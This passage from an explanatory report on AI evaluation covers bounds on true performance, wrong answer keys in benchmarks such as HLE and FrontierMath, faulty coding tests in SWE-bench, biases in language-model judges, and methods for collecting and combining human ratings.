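To calculate true performance exactly, an evaluator would need the valid response set of every item. Collecting these sets is expensive, and impractical if the items keep changing. Guerdan and colleagues propose two ways to get a range for true performance from less information. They describe both in words, and the formulas below follow from their definitions, assuming that every gold label is defensible.

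The prevalence bound requires only an estimate of p, the proportion of indeterminate items. The lowest possible value of true performance is M, which occurs if none of the misses were defensible. At the other extreme, the model missed the gold label on as many indeterminate items as possible and gave a defensible answer each time. This can add no more than p, and no more than the total share of misses:

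M ≤ M* ≤ M + min(p, 1 − M)

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the target system matches the gold label on 700 of them, and 20% of the items are indeterminate. The true performance is then between 70% and 90%.

An evaluator can estimate p by having people examine a random sample of items, but this adds sampling error. If 20 of 100 sampled items were indeterminate, a 95% confidence interval for p would run from roughly 12% to 28%, and the upper end of the prevalence bound could be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

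The partition bound requires the evaluator to know which items are indeterminate. Guerdan and colleagues define these as items whose valid response set has more than one member, although the paper prints "≥ 1", which would include every item. Let q be the share of all items that the evaluator has flagged as indeterminate and on which the target system missed the gold label. Only these misses could be defensible, so:

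M ≤ M* ≤ M + q

In the example, suppose that the 300 misses are distributed as follows.

| | Matches gold label | Misses gold label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as indeterminate | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 580 | 220 | 800 |
| All items | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The 220 misses on unflagged items are wrong, but up to 80 of the other misses may be defensible, so true performance is between 70% and 78%. In the synthetic experiment, too, the partition bound was much narrower than the prevalence bound.

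An indeterminate Yes/No item must have both answers in its valid response set, so all 80 misses are defensible and the true performance is exactly 78%. For items with three or more options, the evaluator can still only give a range, because a model can choose an answer that no reading supports.

These adjustments can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model matches the gold label on 740 of the same Yes/No items and misses it on 20 of the flagged ones. Its measured performance is higher than the first model's (74% to 70%), but its true performance is lower (76% to 78%). It has the higher measured score because it agreed more often with the raters' choice on items where either choice was defensible.

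The calculated range depends on the flags being right. Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting items by how much raters agree, or how consistently a language model responds, and flagging those below some threshold. But careless raters also disagree, and raters with the same background may agree on an ambiguous item. Five Americans could easily all rate the Cheesehead item No, and it would go unflagged. If the model missed the gold label on 30 such overlooked items, its true performance could be as high as 81%, outside the range. Flagging too many items is less serious. If 20 of the 80 flagged misses were on items with only one correct answer, the true performance in the Yes/No case would be 76%, still inside the range.

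Errors in the gold labels can shift the range in either direction. Suppose the gold label is wrong on 60 items that have only one correct answer, and the model repeats the raters' mistake on 50 of these and answers the other 10 correctly. The score is then too high by 40 items, because 50 wrong answers were marked correct and 10 correct answers were marked wrong, so the partition bound should run from 66% to 74%. If the model had instead repeated 10 of the mistakes and avoided 50, the range would be 74% to 82%. The bounds also leave out sampling error in M, which is about 1.4 points (one standard error) with 1,000 items.

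### What to fix, vary and measure

An evaluator planning an experiment can use the graph to decide which nodes to hold constant, which to change on purpose and which to record. Guerdan and colleagues suggest using it, for example, to test prompt robustness, which is whether a model's answers stay the same under trivial changes in wording. If the evaluator rewords the instruction for both the model and the raters, the response and the gold label can both change, and the score will reflect the two changes together. It is better to reword the prompt only for the model and keep the original gold labels. Even then, the new wording has to permit the same readings as the old one. If "derogatory" becomes "offensive to Dutch people", a model is right to change its answer.

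An evaluator can study the rating guidelines by changing the instructions that raters see while keeping the model's responses fixed. To study ambiguity, the evaluator could add context to a random half of the items and measure how much disagreement remains. Recording each rater's background and individual ratings helps in both cases, because a majority vote discards this information.

If the evaluator never varies a node in the graph, the error bars leave out the uncertainty that node contributes. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, standard errors that left out the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

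Deliberate changes are especially useful when several language-model judges score the same answers. The judges may agree because an answer is good, or because they all like long and neatly formatted answers. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that there are cases in which no number of scores could show which explanation is right. They write the scores that a panel gives to one answer as

x = uq + vc

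where q is the quality of the answer, c is a nuisance variable such as length, and the vectors u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to the two. If q and c are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, then swapping quality and length produces exactly the same distribution of scores.

They solve this by changing c but not q. They rewrite some of the answers, for example by removing repetition or adding formatting, and have the same judges score both versions. Subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels the quality term and leaves the judges' reaction to the change, plus some noise. Suppose two judges both give one answer an 8 and a shorter one a 6. If both raise the shorter answer to a 7 after it is padded with repetition, length may account for half of the original difference. VoirDire then gives less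 weight to scoring patterns that are sensitive to such changes.

Shin and Sala tested this on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. On Yelp reviews, the average error fell from 0.694 with the best earlier method to 0.508, a reduction of 26.8%. On RewardBench 2, where judges choose between answers, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 65.8%. On toxicity in Civil Comments, the method did slightly worse than one earlier method, at 73.9% against 74.7%. The method depends on rewriting an answer without changing its quality, because it would treat any such change as a nuisance and partly remove it. It also cannot directly detect a bias that nobody thought to test.

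In *CARE*, an earlier method, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from shared biases without any rewriting. They use an undirected graph in which hidden quality and hidden confounders both connect to the judges' scores. For continuous scores, they can recover the hidden factors if these differ in strength and meet some other conditions, which rules out the symmetrical case in Shin and Sala's proof. They must still decide which factor is quality, and by default they choose the one behind the most shared variation. If length affects all the judges' scores more than content does, this rule will select length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check for such cases.

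Researchers can also intervene inside a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images as well as text, divides a task into smaller ones and draws arrows between them. It then sets the state of a smaller task by putting a corresponding answer into the prompt. If a model misreads a chart and gets the final sum wrong, supplying the correct reading shows whether it can do the arithmetic. This assumes that the model treats a supplied answer like one it worked out itself, which may not be true if it ignores or doubts the hint.

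### What the graph leaves out

The 2024 graph covers only forced-choice tasks, where the evaluator lists the possible answers in advance. A request to summarise a report has too many acceptable responses to list in a valid response set, so neither bound can be calculated in this way. Guerdan and colleagues also warn that their graph may omit causes that matter in some evaluations. The model's earlier exposure to the test questions could be added, with an arrow into its response.

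Leeb and colleagues argue that an incomplete graph is still worth drawing because it can suggest experiments, and later researchers can correct it because its assumptions are explicit. They note that some researchers avoid causal language because explicit assumptions give reviewers more to attack. But a graph that fits the data may still be wrong, as with the competing explanations for the arithmetic results. An evaluator who intends to act on a particular arrow, for example by paying for new training data, needs evidence from an experiment that changed the node where the arrow starts.

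A task with no indeterminacy can still measure the wrong construct. Under the word-list rule for derogatory comments, p and q are both zero, and if the gold labels are correct, measured performance equals true performance. No calculation within the graph would reveal that the rule misses veiled insults, because V contains the answers that are correct under the instruction, even if the instruction is poor.

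Other researchers have drawn graphs that include the ability being measured. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat benchmark scores as combinations of a few hidden capabilities that affect one another. They control for the base model, because two models built on the same base may have similar strengths for that reason alone. The statistical model in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* has arrows from a language model's size to its capabilities and from its capabilities to its scores, with measurement error added to the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than statistical models that relate scores to size without measurement error. Both papers assume the arrow from capability to score. Borsboom and colleagues' causal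 account of validity requires that arrow to exist in reality, and a good fit to the scores does not establish that it does.

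## Checking the questions and the answer key

The bounds on true performance depend on every gold label being defensible. But some are wrong, even in subjects such as physics and chemistry, where a well-written question has only one right answer.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, had a faulty question about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. In this method, a draft model proposes each piece of text, and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), where each P is the probability that model gives the piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because graphics chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed it to exactly 1, because the two probabilities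 are equal in theory. A model that answered 1 would have been marked wrong under the old key. Someone with real hardware in mind might still defend the old answer, so it would be safer to also add "in exact arithmetic" to the question.

Other questions have no right answer. One HLE chemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so the proteins and lipids could not add up to the stated total. Coding benchmarks usually use automatic tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can reject correct programs (false failures) or accept incorrect ones (false passes).

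### What a wrong key does to a score

Let A be a model's true accuracy, e the share of items with a wrong key, and q the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. The model can earn a point in two ways. It can answer correctly on an item with a correct key, which happens on a share A(1 − e) of items, or it can make the same mistake as a wrong key, which happens on a share (1 − A)eq. Therefore:

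observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)eq

The formula assumes that wrong keys are equally common on items the model can and can't answer. A four-option question has three incorrect options, so q is 1/3 if wrong answers are spread evenly over them. With a true accuracy of 96% and wrong keys on 5% of items, the observed accuracy is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.913. The wrong keys lower the measured score by 4.7 points, and they would lower a perfect model's score to 95%.

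The table repeats the calculation for other models, still with 5% wrong keys and four options.

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Points lost | Share of recorded misses that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.0% | 0 | 2% |
| 50% | 48.3% | 1.7 | 5% |
| 80% | 76.3% | 3.7 | 17% |
| 96% | 91.3% | 4.7 | 55% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.9 | 83% |

Wrong answer keys lower a strong model's score more than a weak model's, because a wrong key takes away a point only when the model's answer is correct. A model that guesses at random loses nothing on average, because it matches wrong keys as often as right ones. When a model's true accuracy is close to 100%, most of its recorded misses come from wrong keys, so reading through them reveals little about the model. Progress also becomes harder to see. A model with 98% true accuracy makes half as many mistakes as one with 96%, but its recorded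 failure rate is only about a fifth lower (6.9% against 8.7%).

The value of q has little effect on a strong model's score. Even if every wrong answer matched the wrong key (q = 1), the 96% model would score 91.4%. For weaker models q can matter more, and it can be well above chance if the key contains a common misconception that the models reproduce.

Top scores on some current benchmarks are high enough that a few wrong keys would make a difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. At 98%, a model misses about 11 prompts, so five wrong keys could account for nearly half of its misses. The prompts come in 136 families of four, and a stricter measure rewards consistent success within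 a family. Five wrong keys in five different families would affect 0.9% of the prompts but 3.7% of the families. The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, so explaining their failures would take far more than five wrong keys.

### Finding the wrong keys

An auditor who knows e and q can reverse the formula to estimate true accuracy from observed accuracy O:

A = (O − eq) / (1 − e − eq)

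To estimate e, the auditor draws a random sample of items and has at least two experts answer each one independently, without seeing the key, because seeing it first may bias them toward accepting it. If their answers differ from the key, they compare their working with the author's solution and decide whether the key is right, wrong or impossible to verify.

Suppose they find 10 wrong keys in a sample of 200 items. The estimate of e is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. For a model with an observed accuracy of 91.3%, the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from about 93% to 100%. The formula is useful for judging whether a benchmark has a serious problem, but an evaluator who needs to compare two strong models has to find and fix the wrong keys.

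Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, most of it spent confirming correct keys. Strong models can help find suspicious items. If several models from different developers agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert should check the item. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each HLE question eight times and compared the answers with the key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used model errors in a similar way to revise samples from fifteen older benchmarks into "platinum" benchmarks, with as few wrong or ambiguous labels as possible.

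An auditor who checks only the items that a model missed will overestimate its accuracy. Correcting the key on those items can only raise the model's score or leave it unchanged, and the model keeps any points it earned by giving the same wrong answer as the key. If key errors are random, the remaining bias is (1 − A)eq, where A is the model's true accuracy, e is the share of items with a wrong key, and q is the probability that the model's answer matches the key when both are wrong. This bias is tiny for a strong model, but it can be much larger when models share the key's misconceptions, and it can distort comparisons between models.

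| Questions with a wrong key | X's answer | Y's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Correct | Correct |
| 20 | Same mistake as the key | Correct |
| 20 | Correct | Same mistake as the key |

Each model loses credit for 40 correct answers and gains credit for 20 incorrect ones, so both score 78%. An auditor who then reviews only the answers marked wrong for X finds 40 of the 60 wrong keys. Correcting those keys raises X to 82%. Y gains credit on 20 questions and loses it on 20 others, so it stays at 78%, and two equally good models now appear to be four percentage points apart. Reviewing only the questions on which both models were marked wrong would treat them equally, but it would find only 20 of the wrong keys.

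Experts who check the items that strong models miss can estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark if they also check a random sample of the other items, mixed in so that they can't tell which ones are under suspicion. Suppose several strong models all miss 100 of 1,000 items, and experts find that 50 of those are faulty. They also check 150 of the other 900 items and find 3 faulty, which suggests about 18 faulty items in that group. The estimated error rate for the benchmark is then 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. Someone who saw only the first result might report that half the items are faulty. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second group, since 3 in 150 is compatible with anything from about 4 to 50 faulty items among the 900.

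### Repairing, removing and rescoring

Sorting the defects by type shows what kind of repair each item needs. Zhai and colleagues use five categories of defect for the question (such as missing information), four for the final answer (such as an incomplete answer) and ten for the question author's written reasoning. Errors in the reasoning don't affect a score if the grader looks only at the final answer, but they often point to an error that does.

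A repaired question should still test what its author intended. For HLE, two expert teams proposed repairs separately, and a third group chose between them or combined them. If nobody could settle the answer, the item went into an "uncertain" set.

Removing items is quicker than repairing them, but it can change what the benchmark measures. Zhai and colleagues reviewed the question statements of HLE items that had failed the first check. They judged more than 92% valid in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but only 30% in physics and 22% to 27% in engineering, in the humanities and social sciences, and in a mixed category called "Other". In the categories with low percentages, they rated most of the remaining statements uncertain and very few definitely wrong. Dropping every doubtful item would therefore give more weight to subjects where answers are easy to check.

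After correcting the questions or the answer key, the evaluator has to rescore every model in the comparison. The evaluator can reuse stored answers if only the key changed, but the models have to answer any reworded question again. The revised benchmark also needs a new version number, because its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was made harder than older tests such as MMLU because models had scored above 90% on them. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, questions were kept only if leading models failed them, and experts then reviewed these in two rounds.

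This kind of selection also raises the proportion of wrong keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and a screening model can answer 80% of the submitted questions correctly. With q at 1/3, the model appears to fail 23.7% of the questions, and about 20% of those have a wrong key. If the model can answer 96% correctly, the proportion with a wrong key rises to 56%. The expert reviewers then have to find all of these errors. Scale AI, a data company that helped create HLE, also offered rewards for reporting faulty questions until 21 March 2025.

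Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions and published their results in February 2026. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the author's reasoning, and the uncertain questions may be fine, so these counts do not show that nearly three quarters of the questions were wrong. Zhai and colleagues do not report a single error rate for the questions and answers, but their scores allow a rough estimate. The revisions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38.0 points on text-only items with a revised question or answer, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If those items account for the entire gain, they make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the six other models in the results table.

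| Model | Original HLE | Revised HLE | Items with a revised question or answer, before | The same items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

No model overtook another, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 to 4.9 points. The most common fault in the final answers was being incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. In the computer science questions, 94.6% of the defects were errors of notation or terminology.

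The repaired questions seem to be easier than the rest, at least for some models. Assuming they make up 26% of the set, Grok 4.1 answered about 24% of the other questions correctly and 43% of the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 answered about 40% and 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro did nearly equally well on both. Selection could explain this, since an easy question can pass a filter for hard questions if its key is wrong. But the experts also used model answers to find and repair faulty items, which may have biased some of the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. The unrevised questions may also contain more wrong keys, particularly among the 689 uncertain ones. A blind check of the revised keys by outside experts would help tell these explanations apart. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the Qwen model in the results gained 8.2 points, about as much as its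 competitors.

The audit also suggests reviewing a model's confident misses first, since they are more likely than hesitant ones to reveal errors in the question or key. On HLE, models state how confident they are, and calibration error measures how far this confidence is from their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised items fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, because the model had often been confident in answers that the old key marked wrong.

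In 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis included HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, in its index of model intelligence. The company describes HLE-Diamond as a "refined and updated" set of HLE questions. Refinement should lower the error rate, but a user would still need an audit of a random sample to estimate how many answers in the key remain wrong. A language model grades responses against the key, and its mistakes add further error.

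FrontierMath, the benchmark of research-style mathematics problems, had a similar share of errors although mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate was about 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest one. The June figure may also count less serious errors, so the difference does not show that the AI-assisted review missed any. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outside mathematicians from finding mistakes in them.

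### Tests that reject good programs and accept bad ones

When tests grade the work, let f be the chance that they reject a correct program and g the chance that they accept an incorrect one. Then:

observed pass rate = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)g

The formula for wrong keys is the special case where f = e and g = eq. If f is 20% and g is 10%, a model that truly solves 80% of the tasks scores 66%, which is 14 points too low, and a model that truly solves 20% scores 24%, which is 4 points too high.

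SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from a larger benchmark, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit, which found that many faulty tests had survived. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

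They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task, for example, was to write a tool to read Python type hints, and the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct program that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

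The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the full share could be higher since nobody audited the rest. The audit was also poorly suited to finding false passes, because a model will tend to consistently solve problems whose tests are too lenient.

If the 82 faulty problems were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. Earlier exposure to the material can therefore hide a faulty test and raise a model's score even if the model is no better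 at programming.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. It describes the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so these are again minimum figures if the filter missed any broken ones.

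The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete work passes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. These false passes may be one reason why the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro is as high as 80.3%. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. With the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4%. Each minimum is larger than the corresponding share of tasks with lenient tests, so the model must also have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the original code. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% therefore does not give a reliable ceiling on the pass rate.

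Tests of multi-step agents can misjudge the steps an agent takes, as well as its result. The grader in an earlier version of τ³-Banking made errors when an agent ran into a problem and then recovered. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version in August 2026. After this and other updates, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

Evaluators can catch some of these faults before testing any model. An empty submission should earn no points, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. To find tests that are too strict, an engineer who hasn't seen the original fix can write a solution from the description alone. If the tests reject a working solution, as they would have for most names other than `get_annotation`, the task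 needs repair.

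## Collecting human ratings when more than one answer is defensible

Auditors can repair an answer key only if each question has a right answer. Nobody can look up whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory, so evaluators have to ask people. The result depends on who rates the items, how many people rate each one, whether raters may give more than one answer, and how evaluators combine the ratings.

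### Who rates, and how many ratings to collect

Ratings describe the population the raters come from. Guerdan and colleagues give users in one region, women over 45 and licensed radiologists as examples. Suppose 10% of Americans and 70% of Dutch people would call the Cheesehead sentence derogatory. A panel that is four-fifths American and one-fifth Dutch would give about 22% Yes answers, and an evenly mixed panel about 40%. Each figure is correct for a population with that mix. A company that wants to know how Dutch customers will react needs Dutch raters, and one that serves both countries should record where each rater comes from so it can report the groups separately.

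The number of ratings an item needs depends on how divided people are. The table shows how often a majority vote among randomly chosen raters would contradict the majority of the whole population.

| Ratings per item | 60% of the population would answer Yes | 90% would answer Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 1% |
| 25 | 15% | Almost never |
| 101 | 2% | Almost never |

Five ratings are plenty for an item on which most raters agree, but they are not much better than a single rating when raters are almost evenly split. An evaluator with a limited budget can collect a few ratings for every item and then more for the items on which the first raters disagreed.

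It also matters what the score is supposed to estimate. Suppose that one chatbot reply in ten would strike 60% of people as toxic, and that each of the others would strike 10%. If the company wants the share of replies that most people find toxic, the right answer is 10%. On average, one rating per reply would give 15%, and a majority vote of five raters would give 7.6%. If the company wants the average share of people who find a reply toxic, the right answer is 15%, and one rating per reply estimates it without bias.

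Evaluators usually use forced-choice forms, on which raters must pick exactly one option. On a response-set form, raters mark every option they find reasonable. With either form, evaluators can keep the share of raters who marked each option instead of reducing the ratings to a majority answer. Shares from response sets can add up to more than 100%, because one rater can mark both Yes and No.

### Disagreement as error and as information

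Three raters might all answer Yes to the Cheesehead question. The first knows the word as a wartime slur, the second meant to press No, and the third finds both answers reasonable but had to pick one. The evaluator would want to keep the first answer, discard the second and count the third rater as accepting both, but a forced-choice form records the same Yes for all three.

The traditional approach treats disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced its best-known model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They assume that each item has one true answer, which nobody observes, and that each rater has their own error rates. The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater departs from these answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters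 who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

If Yes and No are equally common among the true answers, and raters make their mistakes independently, the odds that the true answer is Yes are

P(Yes | ratings) / P(No | ratings) = product over raters of P(rating | Yes) / P(rating | No)

Suppose two raters who are right 95% of the time answer Yes, and three who are right 60% of the time answer No. The odds are (0.95/0.05)² × (0.40/0.60)³, or about 107 to 1 in favour of Yes, even though the majority said No. Weighting raters by accuracy helps when a right answer exists and raters differ in skill or care, as when several radiologists look for a fracture in the same X-ray. The method can also identify people who click at random, without an answer key.

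Weighting raters by how often they agree with the majority works badly on the Cheesehead item. If one Dutch rater sits on a mostly American panel, the model will treat that rater's disagreements with the majority as mistakes. It will then give the rater less weight on other items too, including those where a Dutch reader notices an insult that Americans miss.

Many researchers in language processing now defend the opposite view, perspectivism, which treats disagreement as information that an evaluator should keep. The case for it is strongest when only a tenth of raters find a comment demeaning, but that tenth belongs to the group the comment describes. A majority vote would discard their judgement. Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found that raters' identities affected how they rated the toxicity of comments about identity. However, keeping every disagreement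 also preserves ratings that were simply mistakes.

### A model with errors and real differences

Guerdan and colleagues combine the two views in one model. On a Yes/No item, a rater can accept only Yes, only No, or both. The valid response set described earlier belongs to the item, whereas here each rater has a response set of their own. The model describes how these opinions turn into forced-choice ratings:

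O = F(Eθ)

- θ is a list of the shares of raters who would settle on each response set if they considered the item carefully. This is what the evaluator wants to know.
- E is a matrix of mistakes. For each response set a rater would settle on, it gives the probability of marking each possible set in practice. If nobody makes mistakes, E is the identity matrix and leaves θ unchanged.
- F is a matrix of forced choices. For each response set, it gives the probability that the rater picks each option when the form allows only one.
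- O is a list of the shares of raters who pick each option on the forced-choice form. This is what the evaluator usually sees.

Suppose 30% of raters accept only Yes, 40% accept only No, and 30% accept both. Nobody makes mistakes, and the raters who accept both split evenly when they have to choose one.

| | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters (θ) | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
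| Probability of picking Yes (first row of F) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Probability of picking No (second row of F) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Raters who pick Yes | 30% | 0% | 15% | 45% |
| Raters who pick No | 0% | 40% | 15% | 55% |

When forced to choose one answer, 45% of raters choose Yes, but 60% find Yes reasonable. With a 50% cutoff, a moderator would leave the comment up based on the first figure and remove it based on the second.

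A response-set form removes the effect of forced choice but not the effect of inattention. If a fifth of the raters who would accept both answers overlook the slur and mark only No, then 30% of raters mark only Yes, 46% mark only No, and 24% mark both. The forced-choice form then gives 42% Yes, while 54% of raters mark Yes as reasonable on the response-set form.

Guerdan and colleagues assume that all raters share the same E and F for a given item. Dawid and Skene gave each rater separate error rates, so their model is better at finding careless individuals, but it cannot represent a rater who accepts two answers. The assumption of a shared F can be wrong, because cautious raters might pick Yes whenever both answers seem reasonable, while others pick No.

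### Why forced-choice ratings are not enough

In a different population, 45% of raters accept only Yes, 55% accept only No, and nobody accepts both. The forced-choice form again gives 45% Yes and 55% No, but now only 45% of raters find Yes reasonable, so the moderator should leave the comment up. Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not help to tell the two populations apart.

Infinitely many other mixes of raters would produce the same 45% Yes and 55% No. If a share x of raters accept both answers and split evenly between them, then 45% − x/2 must accept only Yes and 55% − x/2 only No. Since x can be anything from 0 to 90%, the share who find Yes reasonable can be anything from 45% to 90%.

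Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even when raters make no mistakes, an evaluator can recover θ from O only if the task is "fully specified", meaning the form has a separate option for every response set a rater might have. A Yes/No form gives shares for two options, but θ has shares for three response sets, so the equations have too many unknowns and θ is not identifiable from O.

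Adding a Maybe option solves the problem if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever they find both Yes and No reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, and F becomes the identity matrix. Without such exact instructions, some raters would use Maybe to mean that they didn't understand the comment. A clearly defined Tie option works the same way when raters compare two replies. Longer scales are harder to fix this way. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, although raters would probably use only some of them.

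An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can ask some raters to fill in both forms. The useful quantity is the probability that a rater who picked No would also accept Yes, which Guerdan and colleagues call the sensitivity parameter, β:

share who find Yes reasonable = share who pick Yes + β × share who pick No

In the first population, 55 of every 100 raters picked No, and 15 of those 55 accept both answers. β is therefore 15/55, or about 27%, and the formula gives 45% + 15% = 60%. In the second population, β is zero, so the formula gives 45%. A β of just over 9% is enough to move this item across the 50% cutoff.

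### Choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement

Evaluators often use human ratings to choose which language model to use as a judge, and the rating form can change which one they pick. A judge's ratings vary across repeated runs, so the table shows the share of runs in which it gave each rating. The numbers are invented, and the human raters are the first population above.

| | Human raters | Judge X | Judge Y |
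|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Accept only No | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Accept both | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Pick Yes on the forced-choice form | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| Find Yes reasonable | 60% | 45% | 60% |

Judge X matches the forced-choice ratings exactly, but its response sets would lead the moderator to keep a comment that most raters think could reasonably be called toxic. Judge Y has the same response sets as the human raters but scores worse on the forced-choice form, because it always picks No when it accepts both answers, whereas people split evenly.

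Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Each item had at least three human ratings. The final version of the study used nine commercial language models as judges. The researchers gave each judge both forms and sampled ten answers per item.

A judge can be used for content filtering or prevalence estimation. In content filtering, the judge determines which outputs to suppress, and its quality is the share of items on which it agrees with the human raters. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how many outputs have some property, and its bias is the share it flags minus the share that people flag. A judge can do well at prevalence estimation and badly at filtering. If it wrongly flags 5% of items and wrongly passes another 5%, its prevalence estimate has no bias, but it makes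 the wrong decision on 10% of items.

The existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled the human response sets instead of collecting them. They varied β for the human raters over the range they had measured for the judges and calculated a set of human opinions for each value. They then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement and compared it with the judge that did best at filtering or prevalence estimation.

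Judges chosen by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. Judges also differed greatly in how they handled items with two acceptable answers. In an earlier version with eight judges, estimates of β for the fluency of news summaries ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of forced-choice agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

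The results depend on what counts as success. Guerdan and colleagues defined the right filtering decision by the share of raters who find an answer reasonable, which favours measures based on response sets. That definition suits a moderator who wants to catch comments that could reasonably be read as toxic. A company that wants to predict which button its customers would press has a reason to use forced-choice ratings, even if many customers could accept either answer.

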